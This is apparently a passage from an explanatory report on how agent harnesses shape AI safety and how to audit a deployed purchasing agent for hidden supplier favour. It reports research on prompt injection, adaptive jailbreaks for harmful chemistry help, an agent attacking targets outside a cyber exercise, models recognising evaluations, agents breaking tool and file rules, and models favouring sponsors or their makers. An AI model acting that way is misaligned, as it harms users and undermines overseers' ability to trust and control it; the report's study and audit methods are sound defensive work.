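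|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users. A firm that builds its own purchasing harness around one of these models could presumably leave the policy out. For the three older models, unauthorised spending would then be closer to the figures in the first column than to those in the second.

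The most realistic test in the card is a simulation of Codex at work inside OpenAI. The company took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one in the production Codex harness with its system prompt. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. To check the realism, OpenAI showed another model the original and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. It chose Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

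This test includes a real harness, but its design is wrong for finding a loyalty there because it holds the harness constant and changes the model. A bias in the harness would affect both models and largely drop out of the comparison. An investigator who suspects the harness needs to change it and keep the model the same. The harness is also OpenAI's own, running on its employees' tasks, and OpenAI cautions that the results don't directly measure safety for outside customers.

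*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general method and shows that outsiders could use it with public collections of chats. In a study of GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, compared with 54% for a baseline built from difficult prompts. Agents with many tools are the hardest to simulate, because their behaviour depends on files, network services and other things outside the conversation. The chairs face a further obstacle, because public chats could supply realistic user requests but not the purchasing vendor's private prompts and code.

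Two outside groups also tested GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute used a version of Petri in which other language models simulated every tool. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Each figure applies to only one version of the instructions, so neither is the model's true rate. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misconduct it saw as substantial evidence either way.

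GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising them as tests.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The card covers an automated behavioural audit, an examination of the model's internals, tests by the UK institute, and behaviour during pilot use, which is presumably closest to ordinary deployment. In a biology exercise in the card, some of the participants' difficulties came from particular products and tools and not necessarily from the model, so the harness can distort tests of ability too.

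Anthropic has also corrected a model's behaviour by changing the software around it. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged some safety problems that it had largely dealt with by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site. It planned to address them through training in later models. A purchasing vendor who connected either model to a different harness would write a different system prompt, so it would not automatically get the fixes.

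However realistic these tests become, a model developer's system card can't show that the purchasing agent has no hidden loyalty, because another company wrote the agent's harness, possibly after the developer had finished testing.

### What a well-trained model rules out

Model audits are still useful. A model that refuses to lie or steal leaves a dishonest operator with fewer options, and a loyalty trained into a popular model could end up in thousands of harnesses, so one good audit of the model protects many customers. A clean audit also helps a company that has noticed its agent favours A. If the model shows no such preference elsewhere, the harness is the more likely source.

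Refusals have improved, too. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task came across a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. An operator would probably have trouble getting Astra to do something that blatant.

But the attackers in such tests are rarely operators. OpenAI's prompt-injection tests cover two kinds of attack. Astra withstood 99.99% of those in which a user tried to override instructions from the system or the developer, and 99.79% of those in which a third party used text to try to redirect the agent. Resistance to the first kind helps protect an honest operator from a dishonest user. In the chair example, the operator is dishonest and the user is an honest employee, and the same training should make the model follow the operator's tie-break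 rule against the employee.

Auditors could learn more by putting increasingly questionable orders into the system prompt, as a dishonest operator might, and recording where the model starts to refuse. This would establish a limit on what any harness can get the model to do knowingly, but the limit would not apply to orders that look legitimate or to code that acts after the model has finished.

### Readable, but not always available

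A more practical objection is that model audits don't need to catch a loyalty in the harness, because an engineer can look for it by reading the harness. A harness is text and program code, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read.

This is largely right for someone who has the files. Even when a rule is disguised, as with the weight for established relationships, the reader can at least ask who chose it. By contrast, the best configuration in AuditBench missed the trained behaviour in 42% of investigations.

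The prompts and code around a model are easier to read than its weights, but they are often private. Anyone can download and examine the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, while the purchasing vendor's prompts, ranking code and settings may exist only on its own servers, where only its staff can read them.

An independent auditor needs a contract or law that grants access to the harness's files, and some assurance that those files match what is running. Without that access, the auditor can still test the deployed agent from outside, with the vendor's harness in place, and watch where the orders go.

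## How the same model behaves in different harnesses

Testing an agent inside its real harness takes more work than reading a report on its model, and the extra work is only worthwhile if harnesses change how models behave. In 2026 several research groups ran the same models in different harnesses and measured their safety, such as how often a model gives biased answers, helps with a harmful request or obeys instructions hidden in a document. Some found that the harness hardly matters, while others found harnesses that made a model several times easier to attack. Most of this disagreement comes from confusing a harness's average effect with its effect on a particular model and task.

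### Six models and four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four sets of safety questions in four set-ups and scored 60,112 answers. The models, all in their February 2026 versions, included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

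One set-up sent each question straight to the model. The other three were small harnesses:

- **ReAct:** the model could alternate between reasoning and calling simple tools, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent:** a second session of the same model criticised the first answer, which the first session could then revise once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model split the question into sub-questions, separate sessions answered them, and a last call combined their answers.

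The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent harness and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided to treat results within two percentage points of each other as equivalent, and both ReAct and the multi-agent harness were that close to the result for direct questions. Map-reduce lowered the safe share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

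Part of that loss came from the way map-reduce split the task. Three of the four question sets were multiple choice, and the model tended to leave out the answer options when it wrote its sub-questions. In a sample of 150 splits, 75 of the original questions contained option markers, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to the answering sessions did. The last call received the full question again, along with answers that other sessions had mostly written without seeing the options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

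The lower score is therefore partly a measurement problem. In many sessions, the models were answering a different question from the one in the test, so they didn't necessarily become more biased or less truthful.

Gringras also calculated that the type of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of question set explains 15.1%. The 0.5% seems hard to square with a 7.3-point loss, but a rough calculation shows that they fit together. If a share p of answers is safe, the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe outcome is p(1 − p). The average of the four safe rates is 73.7%, which gives a total variance of about 0.194. The variance between the four rates themselves is only about 0.00086, so

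0.00086 / 0.194 ≈ 0.4%

Nearly all the variation is between individual answers, because some questions are much harder than others. The choice of harness can account for a tiny share of the variation and still make a difference that users would care about.

Averaging over models hides even more variation. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion, from 33.8% to 34.2%, but the shares for individual models changed much more.

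| Model | Asked directly | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro is missing because the provider had answered these questions with a different Gemini model. Opus was the most resistant of the five when asked directly, but third under map-reduce. A company that chose Opus for its independence of judgement and then ran it in a map-reduce harness would have lost much of that independence.

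The text inside a harness can matter more than its structure. In a separate experiment, several harnesses made the same four model calls and differed only in their instructions. With mild instructions, accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than four points for every model. With instructions to check strictly for bias, accuracy fell for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models became too cautious and more often replied that a passage did not contain the answer when it did.

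These harnesses were much simpler than commercial ones. The tools in ReAct were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the model used them in only about a quarter of the runs. The questions tested what models say, not what they do with real tools. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points with Opus excluded from the analysis.

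### Chemistry agents and the change in attack success

Much larger effects appeared in harnesses that other researchers had built for scientific work. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, took five of these and ran four OpenAI models with and without each of them. They used 50 requests for help in making chemical compounds more harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the system gave harmful help. To find out what the harness contributed, they subtracted the rate for the model alone:

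ΔASR = ASR(model in harness) − ASR(model alone)

Both rates are measured on the same requests, presented in the same way. A positive ΔASR means the harness made harmful help more common, and a negative ΔASR means the harness made it less common.

The researchers sent some requests as written, three times each, and counted a success if any of the three answers was harmful. They also tried an adaptive attack, in which a program kept rewording the request in response to the model's replies. The table gives some of the results. Its first row shows the success rate for the model alone, and the other rows show the change from that rate in percentage points.

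| | GPT-5.2, direct request | GPT-6 Luna, direct request | GPT-5.2, adaptive attack | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 56% | 2% |
| CACTUS | +2 | −2 | −20 | +58 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | 0 | +20 | +58 |
| Biomni | +22 | 0 | +20 | +54 |
| STELLA | 0 | −2 | +6 | +52 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | 0 | +2 | +36 |

Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help for one of the 50 direct requests, which made no attempt to trick it. In the DrugAgent harness, it did so for 36. DrugAgent made no difference to GPT-6 Luna. The CACTUS harness protected GPT-5.2 against the adaptive attack but left GPT-5.5 very vulnerable to it, so anyone who tested only one of these two models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

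Each of the 50 requests is worth two points, so the smallest changes in the table rest on one or two requests. Counting the worst of three answers also enlarges some differences. Measured by single answers, GPT-5.2's rate in DrugAgent rose from 1.3% to 50.0%, an increase of 48.7 points instead of 70. The researchers ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination because of its cost. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers.

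The experiment also doesn't show which part of a harness causes the change. Under the adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 54% in STELLA, compared with 52% without the external tools and 56% without the memory. In Biomni, the rate rose from 56% to 60% without tools. Most of the effect remained each time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the instructions, the extra context, the repeated calls and how the harness organises the work may all contribute. Nobody can yet predict from a list of a harness's features how it will affect a model's refusals.

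### The same model, four times as easy to attack

In the chemistry tests, the user had bad intentions, whereas *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied honest users whose agents come across hostile text. Each of its 128 tasks combines an ordinary request with an instruction hidden in something the agent has to read, such as a web page, a stored note or the description of an extension. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instruction. The researchers tested 14 pairs of model and harness, with three runs of every task. Four of the models ran in all three harnesses.

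| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, even though the model completed nearly as many of the users' tasks in Nanobot (92.9%) as in OpenClaw (95.3%). GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses.

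In one case, GLM-5.2 handed over newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues think the harnesses may give the model different information about where a text comes from and who has authorised an action, though they caution that single runs cannot prove this. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly pointed out a security risk in 92.2% of runs, but in at least 46.9% of runs the attack succeeded despite the warning. GPT-5.4 scored the runs, and its verdicts on attack success matched fixed checks in 89.7% of a sample.

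An agent can also overstep its limits without any attacker. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set 210 ordinary tasks with rules about which tools and files an agent may use and what information it may pass on. They logged every step and gave each configuration an adherence score, where 1 means no violations. Three of the models ran both in OpenClaw and in their own maker's harness:

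| Model | OpenClaw | Maker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) |

All three models completed more of their tasks in their own developer's harness, but only the Claude models also followed the rules better there. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's drop in compliance to the much larger number of actions it took in Codex, since they found that violations increase with the number of actions. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model is safest in the harness its developer built.

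Dividing the work among several agents made adherence worse. The score fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for tool use and from 0.85 to 0.63 for access to files and other resources. The multi-agent harness in Gringras's experiment had a near-zero effect, but its second agent only reviewed an answer. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested had different roles and permissions and passed information to one another, so there were more ways to break a rule.

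### When changing the model matters more

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTBENCH*, compared the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the harness. They wrote 300 tasks containing hostile text, and a harmless twin for each. When they ran 15 models in the same harness, OpenClaw, attack success ranged from 10.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a spread of 84.3 points. When they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in six harnesses, it ranged from 73.7% to 94.4%, a spread of 20.7 points. They concluded that the model matters more than the harness.

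The comparison is somewhat uneven. Fifteen models will usually produce a wider range of results than six harnesses because there are more of them. More importantly, the harness comparison used the model that was easiest to attack, and such a model may follow hostile text in almost any harness. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses on coding tasks. The choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more, while weaker ones were vulnerable in every harness. With a stronger model, the six harnesses might well have produced a wider spread.

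Even with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the harness greatly affected how well some attacks worked. Yao and colleagues scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how fully it worked. For attacks that plant false entries in the agent's memory, the score ranged from 0.24 to 0.98 across the six harnesses. For attacks that deceive the agent into misusing a tool, it stayed between 0.91 and 1.00. The harness controls what goes into memory and when the model sees it again, so it has more influence over memory attacks.

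In HarnessRisk, attack success also depended more on the model than on the harness, on average. It ranged from 24% to 67% across the four models, averaged over the three harnesses, and from 33% to 55% across the harnesses, averaged over the models. Both benchmarks tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw and Hermes, with opposite results. Attacks succeeded more often in Hermes in one benchmark (65.4% against 54.0%) and more often in OpenClaw in the other (94.4% against 79.2%). The benchmarks used different attacks and different versions of OpenClaw. A harness that is safer against one set of attacks may be less safe against another.

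### How a small average can hide a large effect

A formula from research on programming ability helps to put these results together. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results of coding agents and wrote the ability of an agent as a sum:

θ = μ + γ + δ

Here μ is the model's contribution, γ is the harness's contribution regardless of the model, and δ is what remains for that particular pair of model and harness, including random variation between runs. Most models on the public leaderboard had run in only one harness, which makes μ and γ hard to separate. Bulut therefore also looked at the 35 runs in which ten models and ten harnesses overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the pair for 5%. These estimates are imprecise, and the harness's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

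Those percentages are for coding, not safety, but any score can be divided the same way. In the sycophancy results for map-reduce, γ is close to zero and nearly all of the effect is in δ, so the average over models shows almost none of it. Both parts contribute for GLM-5.2, whose attack success was 42 points higher in OpenClaw than in Nanobot. About 22 of those points are the average difference between the two harnesses, and the other 20 are specific to GLM-5.2.

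A company buys one combination, so it needs the whole sum for that combination. Suppose that 100 companies use purchasing agents, each in a different harness and each placing the same number of orders. Ninety-nine of the harnesses split equal offers evenly between suppliers A and B, and one sends 90% to A. Across all the companies, A's share is

0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 90% = 50.4%

By the same calculation as before, the choice of harness explains about 0.6% of the variation in who gets an order. A survey of all 100 would correctly show that harnesses have almost no effect on average, even though the company with the biased harness sends A 40 percentage points more of its tied orders than it should.

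In a disloyal harness, code that removes B's offers before the model sees them would shift orders by a similar amount with any model, so its effect would be mostly γ. The effect of a flattering tool description depends on the model, so part of it would be δ. This is an inference from the safety experiments and the earlier experiments on tool descriptions, and nobody has measured these effects in a disloyal harness.

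### No study tested for loyalty

None of these experiments gave a harness a hidden principal or measured whether an agent favoured one person or company over another. Bai and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who control the system prompt or the platform, and a disloyal operator controls both. A purchasing agent that sent every tied order to A could do well on all of these tests, because ordering chairs from an approved supplier breaks none of the rules the researchers checked. The same agent could refuse the chemistry requests, ignore hostile web pages and use only the files it was allowed to use.

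The differences between harnesses were presumably side effects of ordinary engineering decisions, such as how to split a task or label a document, so the results don't show how common covert loyalties are. The measurements do support testing the agent as deployed, since someone who had tested GLM-5.2 only in Nanobot would have badly underestimated its risk in OpenClaw.

The same evidence makes intent harder to establish. Harnesses often change a model's behavior in ways nobody planned, so a preference for A that appears in only one harness could still be an accident.

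## How to test a deployed agent for undisclosed favour

Suppose the company that ordered the chairs notices that supplier A wins far more often than B and wants to know why. It can test its purchasing agent in four steps. It records what enters and leaves the harness, compares this with what the vendor has declared, swaps the suppliers' names to see whether the choice follows the name, and then replaces parts of the harness one at a time to find the cause. The first two steps take little work and may reveal the cause if someone wrote the preference in plain text. Swapping the names takes more work but needs no access to the vendor's code.

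### Recording requests and actions

To capture requests, an auditor puts a logging proxy between the harness and the model's provider. The proxy is a small server that saves each request, forwards it, and saves the reply. The auditor should keep every request in a session, including those to subagents, whereas Paixão and colleagues kept only first requests.

The auditor can also compare later captures with the first. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) analysed 49 coding-agent sessions that a proxy recorded over five days in March 2026. Within a version, the structure of the system prompt stayed the same except for a section with details such as the date and the working directory. If an agent behaves like this, any other difference between the system prompts of two sessions on the same version needs an explanation. These sessions can't show what other customers receive, though.

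The auditor also has to record what happens outside the model. The safety benchmark by Liu and colleagues is a good example of how to do this. It runs agents against mock services with known starting data, logs every tool call, file access and message between agents, and saves the state of the environment before and after. It hides the scoring rules from the agents until the run ends, and its scores don't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

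In the chair example, the auditor would set up a mock catalogue and mock order systems for A and B, and so would know exactly which offers went in and which order came out. The benchmark has no rules about favour, so the auditor would have to add some, such as "every offer in the catalogue must reach the model".

| Compare | With | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the catalogue returned | Offers in the request to the model | Code that sorts or filters |
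| The model's tool call | The order the supplier received | Code that changes arguments |
| The model's final answer | The text on the employee's screen | Code that edits the report |
| Model calls in the log | Model calls on the provider's bill | Discarded attempts |

If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the company can ask for the vendor's logs, or record only the offers that go in and the orders that come out, which is enough for a swap test.

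### Comparing the record with what the vendor declares

The auditor next lists every recorded rule that could affect a choice between suppliers and checks whether the vendor has declared it. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that no standard mechanism exists for disclosing an agent's conflicts of interest, so the company may have to ask the vendor for a list of its preferred suppliers, commissions, sponsored results and default values.

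An auditor can use an undeclared rule to decide what to test, but the rule isn't proof of a covert loyalty. It may be an old default that everyone forgot.

Paid content can also enter through the tools. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues contacted 332,130 public MCP server addresses for *Ads for Agents* (2026), and 101,363 answered with a list of what they offered. The researchers called read-only tools with generated queries and looked for advertisements in the results. They confirmed ads from 226 servers. On about half of those, the server's operators had inserted the ads themselves.

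Advertising is therefore still rare in these tools, but it is poorly labelled. Of 6,499 ads, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. The researchers also looked for four other disclosures: the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship, and a separation from ordinary results. They found that 42.2% of the ads had none of the five, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. A harness that copies such a result into the conversation gives the model a paid recommendation that looks like an ordinary one, and the harness's developers may not know.

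Many of the ads also changed when the researchers asked about the same topic with an intention to buy, but each tool's labelling stayed the same. An auditor who only asked the purchasing agent for information about chairs could therefore miss ads that appear when someone tries to order them. The counts are a lower limit, because another 159,724 servers required credentials and the researchers could not see what those servers' customers see.

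### Reading prompts by machine

A captured set of prompts can be too long for a person to read carefully. Mason had language models read the February 2026 system prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and reported 152 findings. The total cost was $0.27, excluding one model's pass, which ran on a subscription.

Arbiter has two methods. The directed one checks pairs of passages against fixed rules, such as whether one passage requires what another forbids. Mason applied it only to Claude Code. With 56 passages and five rules, there were about 15,680 possible checks, which a filter reduced to between 100 and 200 relevant pairs. The method found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. For example, one passage required the model to always use its to-do list tool, and another forbade using that tool while saving code changes. Ordinary software could have caught 20 of the 21 problems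 without a language model.

The undirected method produced the 152 findings. A model reads the whole prompt with a deliberately vague instruction to note anything interesting, then each later model receives the earlier findings and looks for what they missed. Ten models read Claude Code's prompt in turn and reported 116 findings, while two models reported 15 for Codex and three reported 21 for Gemini CLI. One finding was that Gemini CLI's format for summarising long conversations had no field for the user's saved preferences, so they would be lost when a conversation was shortened. In a purchasing agent with the same flaw, an employee's request to treat both suppliers alike could be lost halfway through a session.

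Nobody knows how many of the 152 findings are correct. In October 2026 Mason corrected the paper's account of its safeguards. There was no recorded human verdict on each finding, and the models could not confirm one another's findings because they were instructed not to repeat any.

Even a tool that found every contradiction would be poor at detecting covert loyalties, because a rule such as "prefer established suppliers" need not contradict anything. Whether the rule is disloyal depends on who gains from it and whether the company knows, and neither fact is in the prompt.

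An auditor could, for example, ask the models instead to list every rule that might decide between two suppliers and say which kind of supplier would gain. At these prices, an auditor could easily do this for every captured request. Mason did not try it, so its success rate is unknown, and at best it would produce a list of suspect rules. The models should also receive the whole request, because the prompt text alone can omit tool definitions. Between two versions of Claude Code that Mason compared, tool definitions fell from 35% to 13% of the prompt text because Anthropic had moved them to a separate field.

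### The swap test

A swap test repeats a task with only the possible beneficiary's identity changed. The auditor prepares two equal offers for 400 chairs. In one set of runs, or arm, offer 1 carries A's name and offer 2 carries B's. In the other arm, the names change places. The measure is

S = P(offer 1 chosen | it carries A's name) − P(offer 1 chosen | it carries B's name)

If the agent always picks one of the two offers, S also equals the overall rate at which it chooses A minus the rate at which it chooses B. If S is zero, the name makes no difference. The harness that gives A 90% of tied orders would choose offer 1 in 90% of runs when it carries A's name and 10% when it carries B's, so S would be 80 percentage points. Because each offer appears under both names, any small advantage one offer has over the other cancels out.

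In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 models that searched for products, hotels and academic papers. They chose pairs of results that met the same requirements, swapped the websites the results appeared to come from, and showed each pair in both orders. All 12 models chose the same content more often when it seemed to come from a site they had favoured in earlier searches. The differences ranged from 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance, to 64.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick when it chose products.

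When exchanging two suppliers' identities to test a deployed agent, the auditor has to swap everything that identifies them, including account numbers, web addresses and bank details, because the harness may identify a supplier by a number instead of its name.

Models often favour whichever option comes first, by about 72 points in Wang's test of identical tools, so the auditor should also alternate the order in which the catalogue returns the offers. This has to happen before the harness receives them. If the harness favours A by listing it first, reordering its output would remove the bias the test is meant to find.

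The wording of the request can hide a bias as well. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using twelve models. A user instruction of about thirty tokens removed the bias in all of them, except where the sponsored product was harmful. An auditor who always asks for a comparison table might therefore miss a bias that affects employees who type "get me some chairs". Test requests should look like the company's real ones.

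A swap test detects favour that depends on a supplier's identity, so it can miss a rule based on other attributes. The purchasing code that discards offers more than 5% below the median price treats suppliers A and B alike when they charge the same. To find such a rule, the auditor has to vary price, delivery time and length of the relationship one at a time, and check who benefits from the pattern of decisions.

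### How many runs it takes

Agents vary from run to run, so a small test can produce a difference by luck. Two conventions set the sample size. At 5% significance, a fair agent has a 5% chance of looking biased, and at 80% power, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real bias of the stated size. If offer 1 wins a share p₁ of runs under one name and p₂ under the other, the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

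n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect 50% against 60%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 388, so about 390 runs per arm is sensible, or 780 in all. Detecting 50% against 51% takes about 39,000 runs per arm, because the numerator barely changes but the denominator is a hundred times smaller.

The formula assumes independent runs. If a model always gives the same answer to a request, 390 repetitions of that request provide no more evidence than one. The auditor should vary the items, quantities and wording, and treat all the runs of one request as a group in the analysis, as Song and colleagues did.

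*Value Leakage* (2026) illustrates how much testing it takes to detect small effects. It collected 21,000 responses per model, asking how likely it was that artificial general intelligence would come from language models by 2035 and varying which AI company a post in the prompt tagged. The largest effect in favour of a model's own maker was in Claude Opus 4.7, which gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic.

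Weak favouritism can therefore be too small for any single customer to detect and still be worth a lot of money. When S is one point, A wins 50.5% of tied orders. A company that places 1,000 such orders a year at $200 each sends A five extra orders, which are worth $1,000 in total and are far too few to notice. Across 10,000 such companies, A gains $10 million a year.

Only someone who can combine data from many customers, or pay for 78,000 test runs, has a good chance of detecting occasional favour from the agent's behaviour. That could be the vendor, a regulator or a consumer organisation. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, and its partners plan to test benchmarks that measure whether AI systems are loyal to their users. Reading the code avoids this problem, because a line that applies the favour in one case out of a hundred is as visible as one that always applies it.

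A small average may also come from a strong preference that rarely applies. If S is 40 points on one order in 40, such as furniture above a certain price, and zero on the rest, it averages one point overall. An auditor who tested that kind of order separately would need only about 21 runs per arm. Testing several kinds of order in moderate numbers is therefore better than running one huge test on a mixture.

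### The model's own favourites

If the swap test finds that the agent prefers A, the preference may come from the model itself. Training leaves models with biases about companies, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 found these biases in many kinds of choice.

*PriceBench* (2026) tested models as hotel-booking agents. With price and the measured signs of quality held equal, 11 of 23 models preferred all five hotel chains in the test to an independent hotel. The number fell to seven after controlling for neighbourhood. Different models favoured different chains, and models from the same company were no more alike in their preferences than models from different companies.

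It is less clear how much such preferences matter when one offer is better. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that well-known brands won almost every time when products were identical, but lost this dominance as soon as quality differed at all. Song and colleagues found a more persistent effect. They looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. The worse item won 68% of the time (the median across models and domains) when it came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, and 2% of the time when the sites were reversed.

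Missing information may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues used real search results, which often leave out a price, and saw agents assume that a favoured retailer was cheap. When they added the same price to both products, all five models chose the favoured retailer less often, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. An audit should therefore include some complete offers and some with missing information. The auditor should also raise A's price in small steps until the agent switches to B, to learn how much the preference could cost the company.

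Models can also favour the companies that made them. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks that needed an outside service available from several companies, such as storage or translation. They compared how often a model chose services from its own maker or a close partner with how often three unaffiliated models chose the same services. Six of the ten affiliated models showed a clear preference when they wrote code directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the strongest, choosing Google's services 18.8 points more often than the unaffiliated models did.

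When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as an agent building a set of ten files, the gap grew to 39.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4.5 points below the unaffiliated models to 16.3 points above them. Part of the increase came from working as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 79.0% of the time as an agent, but 43.2% when it wrote the same ten files in a single reply without tools. Catal and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence of intent.

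To separate the harness's effect from the model's, the auditor repeats the swap test with the same model in a neutral harness and subtracts:

F = S(model in the vendor's harness) − S(model in a neutral harness)

A neutral harness gives plain instructions, describes both suppliers' tools in the same words, and passes on every offer in random order. If S is 30 points in the vendor's harness and 22 in the neutral one, most of the preference comes from the model. Another vendor's agent might then show the same preference if it uses the same model.

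The baseline has to use the same model as the deployed agent, because *PriceBench* shows that another model from the same company may have quite different preferences. The settings should match too, because Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that an offer's position affected shopping agents' choices mainly when the models used little reasoning. The neutral harness should also take the model through similar steps, since working as an agent can double a preference. An auditor who measured the baseline in a simple chat could blame the vendor for a bias that appears in any agent built on that model.

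No harness is perfectly neutral, so building two or three is worthwhile. If their results differ by ten points, an F of eight is weak evidence of favour. Subtracting one value of S from another also adds uncertainty. To detect a ten-point difference between them, the auditor needs about 785 runs in each of four arms, or roughly 3,140 in total.

Most of these experiments concern commercial choices. A political swap test could give the agent the same speech under two politicians' names and ask for a summary each time. This is harder to score than an order for chairs, because someone has to judge which summary is more favourable. A fair summary might also mention the speaker's record, so the two could differ even if the agent favours neither politician. Where possible, the auditor should ask for a choice that can be counted, such as which of two speeches to put at the top of a briefing.

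### Finding the component responsible

If the vendor's harness adds to the preference, the auditor keeps the model fixed and replaces one component at a time with a neutral version. For example, the auditor might reduce the system prompt to a plain statement of the task, use the same wording for both suppliers in the tool definitions, or replace the sorting code with a simple function that returns every offer. After each change, the auditor runs the swap test again.

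Replacement alone can mislead if two components favour A and either would be enough. The auditor should therefore also work in the opposite direction and insert each of the vendor's components into the neutral harness. Suppose S is 40 points in the vendor's harness and 4 in the neutral one, and the tests give these results:

| Component | S after replacing it in the vendor's harness | S after inserting it in the neutral harness |
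|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 38 | 6 |
| Tool definitions | 37 | 33 |
| Sorting code | 36 | 35 |

The second column shows that the tool definitions and the sorting code can each produce most of the preference. The first column makes every component look unimportant because removing either of these two leaves the other in place, and it still produces most of the preference.

If the system prompt is the cause, the auditor can remove half of it, test again, and keep halving the part responsible. With 16 paragraphs this takes four rounds. A strong preference can be traced with few runs. When S is about 40 points, for example, each round needs only about 40. The auditor can shorten the search by first checking the recorded requests for missing offers.

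Experiments on single components suggest how large the differences might be. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a system prompt that encouraged models to prioritise flights from sponsoring airlines, without strictly requiring it. They picked the sponsors at random in each trial to cancel out the models' existing biases for or against particular airlines. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

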